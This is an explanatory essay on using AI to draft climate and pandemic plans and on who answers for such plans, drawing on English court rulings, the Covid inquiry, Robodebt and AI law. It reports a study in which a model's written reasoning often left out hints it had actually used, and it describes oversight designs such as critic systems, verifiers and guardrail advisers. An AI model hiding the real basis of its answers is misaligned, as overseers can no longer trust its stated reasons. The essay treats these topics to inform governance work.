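Supporters also argue that an AI's assumptions are easier to inspect than a cabinet's. In Britain, cabinet minutes normally stay closed for 20 years, and nobody can put the same decision to the same ministers again with one fact changed. An auditor can run an AI planner a thousand times, changing one input each time. This is a real advantage, but it comes from testing the planner, not from reading its explanations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to questions they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Officials who read an AI's stated reasons for closing schools may therefore learn no more about its actual reasons than they would learn about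 a minister's from a press conference.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board recommends AI and sees great potential in it for monitoring pandemic threats. The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026) adds that this includes detecting outbreaks. But the Board also warns that without effective governance and safeguards, AI could reduce health security and widen the gaps in access that marked Covid-19. For example, a scanning system that worked best in English would warn some countries later than others, and the countries warned first could buy up the tests. These are judgements about what AI could do, not measured effects. Two months after the Board's warning, a UN scientific panel warned that present safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growth, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. The Board wants a permanent independent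 body to track pandemic risk, but its own mandate ends in 2026.

### Separate systems to propose and criticise

If governments are going to use AI for planning, they can at least choose how to organise it. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed one way in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He wants to divide the work so that no single AI system controls a plan from beginning to end:

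1. People state the goal and the limits.
2. Several AI systems each propose a plan.
3. Other systems criticise the plans and look for false claims, hidden costs and ways to fail.
4. People choose a plan, combine parts of several or ask for new ones.
5. Separate systems carry out limited tasks, and others monitor the results.

Large organisations already work roughly like this when they hire competing architects and independent engineers. Each system has to do only a short task, so none needs a goal that lasts thirty years. A proposer that tried to deceive people would also have to get past critics that gain nothing from helping it.

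A climate ministry would need critics that can run simulators with different assumptions, especially about carbon removal, and enough staff to read their criticism. There may be no time for this in a fast-growing epidemic, so a health ministry would need critics to challenge its plans between pandemics, leaving officials with a few prepared options.

The design fails when proposers and critics share a blind spot. Suppose one critic misses a flaw 30% of the time. Three independent critics would all miss it 2.7% of the time, but three copies of one model could all miss it 30% of the time. Different models often share wrong answers, so the real figure is probably between the two. People also choose only from the plans they see, so ministers may not notice if no system proposes a shorter lockdown or a smaller aviation industry.

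### Plans with a checkable guarantee

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues want stronger protection than criticism can give. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose that an AI system's output should come with a guarantee that others can check. This requires three parts:

- **A world model**, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A specification**, an exact statement of which outcomes are acceptable.
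- **A verifier**, which checks whether the plan meets the specification in the world model and produces a proof or a bound on the risk.

With the proof, a government wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote the plan. In the epidemic equations given earlier, for example, people recover at a rate of 0.2 a day, and the specification requires that the epidemic must not grow. A verifier can prove that a measure which cuts transmission by 60% meets this requirement for every value of β up to 0.5. But for a pathogen with a β of 0.6, the reproduction number under the same measure is 0.6 × 0.4/0.2 = 1.2, and the epidemic grows. It could also grow if the public tired of the rules. In both cases the proof is still mathematically correct, but its assumptions no longer hold.

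In climate planning, a verifier could check that a plan stays within the Seventh Carbon Budget for every gas price and every rate of heat pump installation in a stated range. To check whether the plan would survive political change, the world model would have to include voters and future ministers as well. The specification is also difficult to write, because although Parliament can define an emissions limit in tonnes, there is no agreed formula for "no unfair burden on poor households".

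The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led. The agency has since shifted the emphasis from building a dedicated AI system to general tools for writing and checking such models. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that this approach cannot give strong guarantees about the physical world, because models of it are incomplete and the data for them are imprecise. The objection is strongest for whole societies and weaker for narrow systems such as electricity grid controls. A planner might therefore get useful guarantees for parts of a plan, such as that a stockpile will never fall below a set size as long as deliveries arrive within 60 days.

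### Advisers that do not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose removing the AI system's goals instead of checking its plans. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but not act. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. If asked whether a vaccine stockpile would last through a pandemic, it would return a probability and would have no goal that its answer could serve. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

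Bengio and colleagues also want to use such a system as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. A government would have to apply the limit to the whole plan as well as to each step. If each of a plan's 200 steps has an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 87%.

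For climate and epidemic planning, the system would need credible probabilities for events such as a new pathogen in the 2040s or the failure of carbon removal. Averaging over theories accounts for disagreement between models, but the result still depends on the initial probability assigned to each theory, and the data may not settle how probable each one is for decades. The system's predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. If a trusted forecast gives the carbon price only a 60% chance of surviving, the steelmaker in the earlier example won't build its cleaner furnace, and a government with less clean industry to protect may find it easier to cut the price.

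People could also turn the adviser back into an agent. If an official asks it which of a thousand plans is most likely to meet the carbon budget, adopts the top answer and asks again next month, the official is using it as a planner. The official's wording of the question sets the goal, and the adviser will rank plans by that question alone. A plan that meets the carbon budget by closing every steelworks would rank near the top unless somebody had also asked about jobs.

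## Court rulings, public inquiries and laws on who answers for a plan

Even a carefully checked plan can fail, and somebody then has to explain to the public why the country is short of vaccines or over its carbon budget. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Bovens complains that people use "accountability" for almost anything good in government. In the narrow sense he prefers, an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

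In British climate policy the actor is the energy secretary and the main forum is Parliament. The Climate Change Committee reports on progress every year, the secretary must reply, MPs can question the reply, and a minister who does badly may lose the job. Accountability in this sense differs from three things that people often confuse with it:

- **Responsibility** means being in charge of a task or deserving blame for how it went. A minister can be responsible for a failure that nobody ever asks her to explain.
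- **Liability** is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a punishment. It is one possible consequence of being held to account.
- **Transparency** means that information is available. As Bovens points out, a government can publish everything without any forum examining it.

Accountability mostly comes after the event, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also stresses, and for a plan that runs to 2050 that may be too late to be useful. But approving the plan is also an event, so Parliament or a court can ask a minister this year how she decided, even though nobody can yet say whether she was right.

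A person or an organisation will have to answer for any plan an AI system writes. The system can explain the plan and respond to questions, but it has no office or money to lose. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status for advanced robots, so that they could be liable for damage. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that companies could use such a status to shield themselves from liability.

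### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Finding that person was hard long before AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for it. Bovens adds that officials often leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly. He describes four ways to choose who answers:

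- **Corporate:** the organisation answers as a whole.
- **Hierarchical:** the person at the top answers for everyone below.
- **Collective:** any member can be made to answer for the whole group.
- **Individual:** each person answers for their own contribution.

Parliaments usually rely on hierarchical accountability because it is simple, although it can punish a minister for something she had no way of knowing. Bovens considers individual accountability fairer, but it depends on good records. For an AI-written plan, a department would need to record who chose the system, who set its objective, who checked the draft and who approved it.

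Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a new problem, the responsibility gap. People can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict. Some of the harm it causes will therefore be nobody's fault, and Matthias thought society would have to either accept this or give up such machines.

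In 2015 the philosopher Deborah Johnson replied that no technology makes a responsibility gap inevitable. People decide whether to build or buy a system and who will answer for it, and they can refuse to use one that nobody will answer for. The law already holds some parties liable without fault. An employer, for example, often has to pay for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employer was careful.

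Johnson's reply works well for accountability and liability, which institutions can assign in advance, but less well for blame, because naming somebody does not give them knowledge or control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. An official with one afternoon to sign off a 400-page AI draft would be in that position. It is fair to make someone answer for a plan only if they also have the time and access they need to review it and the power to reject it.

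### What English judges expect a minister to know

Two English High Court rulings show how this applies to climate plans. Section 13 of the Climate Change Act requires the energy secretary to prepare policies that he considers will enable the carbon budgets to be met, and section 14 requires him to set them out in a report to Parliament.

The first case concerned the Net Zero Strategy of October 2021. Officials had estimated that the policies they could quantify would achieve 95% of the emissions cuts needed for the Sixth Carbon Budget. According to the High Court's *FoE v BEIS summary* (2022), the department had worked out what individual policies would contribute but left this out of the minister's briefing, which gave only overall effects and did not identify the policies that would make up the missing 5%. The judge, David Holgate, ruled that the minister could not assess the risk of missing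 the target without this information, and ordered a new report by the end of March 2023.

Holgate rejected two of the campaigners' arguments, one that numbers alone must account for 100% of the cuts and one based on human rights. An MP later asked in Parliament why the energy minister had approved the strategy without the necessary information. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* records the government's answer that information on how the policies would meet the budgets had been provided.

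The replacement plan of March 2023 was also challenged in court. Officials told the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, that the policies they could quantify would supply 97% of the savings needed for the Sixth Carbon Budget if delivered in full, and that it was reasonable to expect this. Four months earlier, they had warned that the figure could fall to about 85%. An earlier chart had rated only just over half of the required savings at medium confidence or better. The environment department had described its own figures as "maximum feasible savings rather than a likely scenario".

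The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumption that the policies deliver all their planned savings. If half of those savings are doubtful and only 80% of that half is achieved, the gap grows from 3% to almost 13% of what the budget requires.

In *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security*, the judge, Sheldon (2024), found that officials had advised Shapps to expect every policy in the plan to deliver in full. The government's barrister accepted that not all of them would. The decision therefore rested on an assumption that the evidence did not support, which made it irrational in the legal sense. Even without that assumption, Shapps had no way to work out which policies would fall short or by how much. Sheldon did not think that officials had misled the minister, but they had given him incomplete information. He had to make the judgement himself and could not simply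 rely on their opinion.

Shapps had left the job by then. Leigh Day (2024), solicitors for Friends of the Earth, report that his successor, Claire Coutinho, had to produce a new plan within 12 months. She then lost office, and ministers from another party published the next plan in October 2025.

### Whether an AI-written plan would pass

A minister who relied on an AI-written plan would have to show the same things as Shapps: how much each policy should save, how other measures will fill any gap, and which policies may fall short and by how much. She would also have to show that she weighed all this herself.

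AI could help with everything except the last. The official in charge of the 2023 plan told the court that quantifying the risk for every policy would be extraordinarily complex and need more resources. Sheldon replied that only the riskiest policies needed more analysis, and that officials could have given Shapps one forecast that allowed for failures and another for policies doing better than expected. An AI system that can run the department's models could produce dozens of such forecasts, so the minister might be better briefed than Shapps was.

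The requirement that the minister weigh the risks herself is harder to meet. The High Court (2022) held that a minister takes into account only what she personally knows or what her briefing brings to her attention. The law does not treat her as knowing everything her officials know, and presumably would not treat her as knowing everything in an AI system's calculations. If the plan depends on carbon removal growing by 40% a year, and that figure appears only in a file nobody showed her, she has not considered it.

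English judges usually leave forecasts to people with the right expertise. In the 2022 case nobody questioned the officials' expertise, but campaigners might well dispute whether an AI system's forecasts deserve the same trust. No ruling seems to have settled this. Holgate noted that a court that defers to experts may in return insist on a clear and full explanation of how the minister and officials reasoned. An AI system's written reasons can leave out what actually influenced its answer, so relying on them would be a weak defence. Officials would be safer if they could reproduce the main results with a model they understand.

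The Act says the policies "must" contribute to sustainable development, and Sheldon also found that a merely "likely" contribution did not meet that standard. If an AI system's best estimate were a 60% chance of such a contribution, the minister would not meet the legal test. A department might then be tempted to have the system express more confidence than the evidence allows.

The courts also left the quality of the plan largely unexamined. Sheldon applied only a light review, because the decision involved predictions up to 14 years ahead on matters where judges have no real expertise. A minister could therefore win or lose in court depending on how thorough the briefing was, whether or not the plan will work. Sheldon called Parliament the proper place to examine the policies. But he also ruled that the government did not have to publish its risk analysis for each policy, so MPs may have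 to judge a plan without that analysis unless they ask for it.

### Rulings by international courts

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued before the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little to protect them from heatwaves. The court ruled that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life. It found that Switzerland had not quantified its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed an earlier emissions target.

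The judges said that states should set a date for carbon neutrality and a remaining carbon budget or an equivalent, adopt interim targets, show evidence of whether they are meeting those targets, keep the targets up to date and act in good time. States have wide discretion over how to cut emissions. A plan drafted by AI could meet these requirements as well as any other plan, provided the state can show the evidence.

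The consequences for Switzerland have been mild. Two months after the ruling, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. The Committee of Ministers, a body of European governments that oversees compliance, asked for more information in 2025. It can repeat the request but has no practical way to force a country to adopt a carbon budget.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, found unanimously in an advisory opinion that all states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. It called this standard stringent. Each country's climate pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition. A state that breaches its duties may have to end the breach, promise not to repeat it and, if the link between its conduct and the damage is clear enough, pay reparations.

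Under the opinion, a state also can't escape responsibility for climate harm just because other states emitted too, since an injured country can hold each of them responsible separately. The opinion isn't binding, but lawyers can cite it in national courts. A government that followed an AI system's plan would find it hard to claim due diligence if it had never compared the plan with the best available science.

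### Advisers, models and ministers in the pandemic

Judges ruled on the climate plans within about a year of publication. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report dealt with the flawed influenza strategy, but its report on ministers' decisions did not appear until November 2025. The Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) sums up the four UK governments' response as often "too little, too late".

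The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have started a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. That estimate comes from a model, so it has the same weakness as other simulated comparisons with history. The finding that governments acted too late does not depend on the exact figure, because infections were rising very fast and advisers had warned of this.

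Several findings bear on how ministers might use AI advice:

- **Unclear goals.** The scientific advisory group SAGE gave high-quality advice very quickly, but ministers did not tell it clearly what they wanted to achieve. An AI planner would need the same instruction, and without it would have to guess the goal.
- **One-sided analysis.** East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reproduces part of the report, describes little evidence that decision-makers in any of the four nations received substantive economic modelling. They therefore struggled to weigh one kind of harm against another.
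- **False precision.** According to BBC News, the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told the inquiry that scientists had been wrong to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.
- **Misleading assurances.** The health department gave the impression that it had the crisis under control.

Ministers often said they were "following the science". The inquiry found that this gave the public the misleading impression that decisions rested on SAGE's advice alone, and that it may have contributed to the threats and abuse some experts suffered. A minister who said she was "following the model" would mislead the public in the same way, but the anger would fall on the developers or on the officials who ran the system.

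The inquiry is partly a forum in Bovens's sense. It can compel witnesses, question them in public and pass judgement, but by law it can't rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Bereaved families want names and accountability, but Island FM's *Covid-19 report goes a long way to answering inquiry's critics* describes these as beyond the inquiry's remit. The inquiry did name some people, though. The official summary blames the health department for the misleading assurances, while Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, by barristers for some of the families, quotes the finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave them. By November 2025 he was no longer an MP, so the main consequence left was damage to his reputation.

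The UK Covid-19 Inquiry now monitors whether governments carry out its recommendations. One would put time limits on emergency powers and require regular reports to Parliament on their use. The inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance* also recommends making Northern Ireland's chief medical officer an independent adviser with no managerial duties in the health department. Separating advice from management would also be useful for AI, because an official who bought a planning system has a reason to defend its advice.

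### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented failures of automated government. From 2015, it checked whether people had been overpaid welfare benefits. Its software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the software counted A$1,000 as income in every fortnight on benefits. It then issued a debt, which the person had to prove wrong. The calculation was simple division, without AI, and any official could have spotted the mistake. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

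The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It abandoned the method in late 2019, after a legal challenge. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". The question of who answered for it has a different result for each of the people and bodies involved:

- **The government** repaid or cancelled the debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.
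- **The minister**, Scott Morrison, had taken the proposal to cabinet in 2015. His department had first advised that the scheme needed a new law and then dropped the point. The commission found that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why. He rejected the finding. By then he had already been prime minister and lost an election.
- **Officials** faced a separate investigation, which found in 2024 that 12 of them, including two former heads of department, had broken the public service's code of conduct. It could not punish those who had left.
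- **Possible corruption** went to a new anti-corruption body, which at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. After its own inspector criticized that decision, it said in February 2025 that it would investigate them after all.

The organisation faced heavy consequences, while most individuals lost little more than their reputations, many years later. Morrison and Shapps failed in similar ways. Neither minister had a briefing that explained the problem, and each approved his plan without finding out what was missing.

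Robodebt also came to light because hundreds of thousands of people received incorrect bills and could contest them. People harmed by a bad carbon budget receive no such notice. They may be children today, and they won't be able to show which clause of the plan harmed them.

### What current law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses, and national climate or pandemic planning is not among them. These duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027, include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight by people who are aware of automation bias. A system that drafts a 30-year emissions plan would normally escape them, but some tools for carrying out a plan would not:

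| Use | High-risk under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Drafting a national emissions plan or pandemic strategy | Not on the list |
| Acting as a safety component in running an electricity or gas network | Yes |
| Deciding who is eligible for public benefits, such as a heating grant for poor households | Probably |
| Ranking emergency patients for treatment | Yes |
| Assessing the health risk that a traveller poses at the border, as Greece's Eva did | Probably |

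The list mostly covers harm to identifiable people, so it misses harm spread over a whole population and several decades. A reasonable argument for this is that a draft has no effect until elected politicians approve it, and that heavy duties could discourage small countries from using helpful tools. A separate rule requires governments and others to say when AI wrote text that they publish to inform the public on important matters. The rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility, which would probably exempt most official plans.

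In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. If they don't, they must stop using it, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. An AI planner that makes recommendations could fall under this rule if officials mostly adopted its advice, but an agency could argue that a draft its staff rewrote was not a principal basis for the decision. American courts can also strike down an agency's final decision if the agency fails to explain it, roughly as happened to the English plans.

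The UK has no general AI law, but its central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, including who is responsible for it. This requirement should cover an AI planner. However, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, found only 33 published records in January 2025. The records provide transparency, but no body is required to examine them.

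### What the health treaties require

The International Health Regulations legally require almost every country to detect and report outbreaks. Governments should assess an urgent event within 48 hours and must tell the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if it could become an international emergency. Amendments in force since September 2025 add a new highest alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its duties. They also create a committee of states to support implementation. The United States has rejected the amendments.

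States mostly assess themselves under the International Health Regulations. In February 2026 the WHO counted 195 states that had filed annual reports, 20 that had completed external evaluations and 22 that had finalised national action plans for health security. A country that neglects its laboratories faces criticism but no penalty.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, would require parties to strengthen surveillance, prepare their health workforce and maintain plans for preventing and responding to pandemics. It gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or change national laws. The agreement is not yet in force. States can't sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and it will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. Under the planned system, countries would share samples and genetic data quickly,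 and participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. In February 2026 states were still negotiating the annex and hoped to finish it for that year's World Health Assembly in May.

Neither treaty specifies whether governments may use AI to write their plans. The state has a duty to prepare whether or not it uses AI, so a government could not excuse an empty stockpile by saying that it had followed its software's recommendation.

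### A stockpile plan that misses a disease

Suppose that in 2027 a British health agency asks an AI system to draft a stockpile plan. The system recommends masks, gloves and antiviral drugs for respiratory diseases, but nothing for insect-borne diseases. The agency checks the draft, the minister approves it and Parliament funds it. In 2039 a mosquito-borne virus spreads through the country, which has stockpiled no suitable tests, insecticide or nets.

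A forum would first have to decide whether leaving the disease out was a mistake. Suppose experts in 2027 would have put the chance of such an outbreak at 0.5% a year, or about 6% over 12 years, and that a suitable stock would have prevented £2 billion of harm. The expected benefit of the stock, before discounting, was about £117 million. On the evidence of the time, the plan was wrong to omit it if it would have cost £40 million, but reasonable if it would have cost £200 million. Unless somebody wrote down the estimates in 2027, people will argue about them in 2039 with the outbreak fresh in their minds.

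**The developer** would have to explain why the system overlooked a known type of disease. It might reply that the agency asked about pandemics "like Covid-19", or that the contract required human checks. By 2039 it may be too late to sue the developer. In England, a claim for breach of an ordinary contract usually expires after six years, and a claim over a defective product after ten. The company may also have retired the model, which would prevent anyone from rerunning it to find out what went wrong.

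**The agency** is easier to hold to account because it still exists, though few of the same staff will work there. It would have to show what it asked for and how it checked the answer. Comparing the draft with the five routes of transmission in the government's own strategy would have taken an hour and exposed the gap. If nobody did that, the agency is responsible for the failure, no matter how obscure the model's reasoning was.

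**The minister who approved the plan** had to rely on a briefing. If it listed the diseases left out of the plan, she chose to leave them out and should answer for that. If it did not, the English climate rulings suggest it is fair to ask whether she had enough information to judge the risk herself. A court would not apply those rulings directly, because they interpret the Climate Change Act, and no law sets the same test for a stockpile. She will probably have left the post anyway, since seven people served as health secretary in the 12 years before the July 2024 election.

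The successors of the minister who first signed the plan could have changed it. With a review every four years, two of them would have approved it again, in 2031 and 2035. If the virus caused large outbreaks in southern Europe in 2033, the minister in 2035 would have more to answer for than the first minister, because she would have known more when she approved it.

Parliament is the main body that holds others to account for the plan, but it also shares responsibility, since MPs approved the funding and could have asked what the plan left out. Only voters can judge MPs for this, and many other issues will decide an election in 2040.

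Most of these defences would also be available if officials had written the plan, as they did the 2011 influenza strategy. Using AI adds a party outside government and reasoning that may be impossible to reconstruct. It could also make the investigation easier, because a department that saved the instructions, the data, every draft and a working copy of the model could show an inquiry exactly what the system produced and when, while few departments could account for a meeting in 2027 as exactly.

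### Ways to assign the duty in advance

Several existing practices could settle in advance who will answer for an AI-written plan.

| Proposal | Effect in the stockpile case | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One official has to defend the omission at every review | Senior owners for important models in UK departments | The owner moves on or becomes a scapegoat |
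| Fixed review dates | Ministers decide again in 2031 and 2035 | The 2028 review of the UK pandemic strategy | Reviewers may share the original blind spot |
| Published assumptions | Outsiders can notice that insect-borne diseases are missing | The UK's official economic forecasts | A long list can bury the important items |
| Independent audit | An auditor tests the plan before approval | The Dutch Court of Audit's checks on algorithms | Auditors need skilled staff and access to the model |
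| Compensation without fault | Victims receive money without proving who was to blame | The UK's vaccine damage payments | Nobody has to explain what went wrong |

British departments began naming senior owners for their most important models after 2012, when errors in the government's calculations forced it to cancel a rail franchise competition. A 30-year plan would need a formal handover each time its owner changed, so that each owner answered for a known period. The outgoing owner could sign a short statement of the plan's main assumptions and known gaps, and the new owner could accept it or object within, say, 90 days.

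Publishing a plan's assumptions costs little and helps courts, inquiries and other forums hold planners to account. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, publishes its assumptions and later reports on its own errors. Governments may have good reasons to keep parts of a pandemic stockpile secret, but they can publish the types of disease it covers without revealing where the warehouses are.

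Auditors can find problems that departments miss or don't mention. In 2022 the Dutch Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by government bodies and found that only three met its basic requirements. The algorithms were simpler than an AI planner, so auditors would need more time to audit a planner, and probably access to the model's internals. An auditor who reports to the minister could come under pressure to approve the plan, which is a good reason for the auditor to report to Parliament.

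In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability and found that it improves thinking mainly when people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and expect it to care about how they decided rather than how things turned out. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Officials have more at stake than students, but the results support questioning a minister about an AI-written plan when she approves it, and telling her in advance that she will be questioned.

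Judging only the process is also risky, because officials may learn to produce a perfect file, and an AI system can produce one in minutes. The forum therefore needs to judge some results as well. For example, a planner could deposit dated predictions before approval, and the forum could later check them against what happened.

Clear rules might also lead governments to use AI more. Campbell and colleagues suggest that without a standard framework, elected officials may hesitate to back AI recommendations when the public is watching closely. A minister who knows what she has to check and explain can accept a good AI draft with less fear, and she has more reason to send back a bad one.

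The order of these measures differs between climate and epidemics. A department has months to prepare a climate plan, so it can complete an audit and publish the assumptions before Parliament votes. In an outbreak there may be only days, so the government would have to name the owner and audit the system between pandemics. Emergency decisions that rely on the system could then lapse after a few weeks unless a minister renews them and explains why to Parliament.
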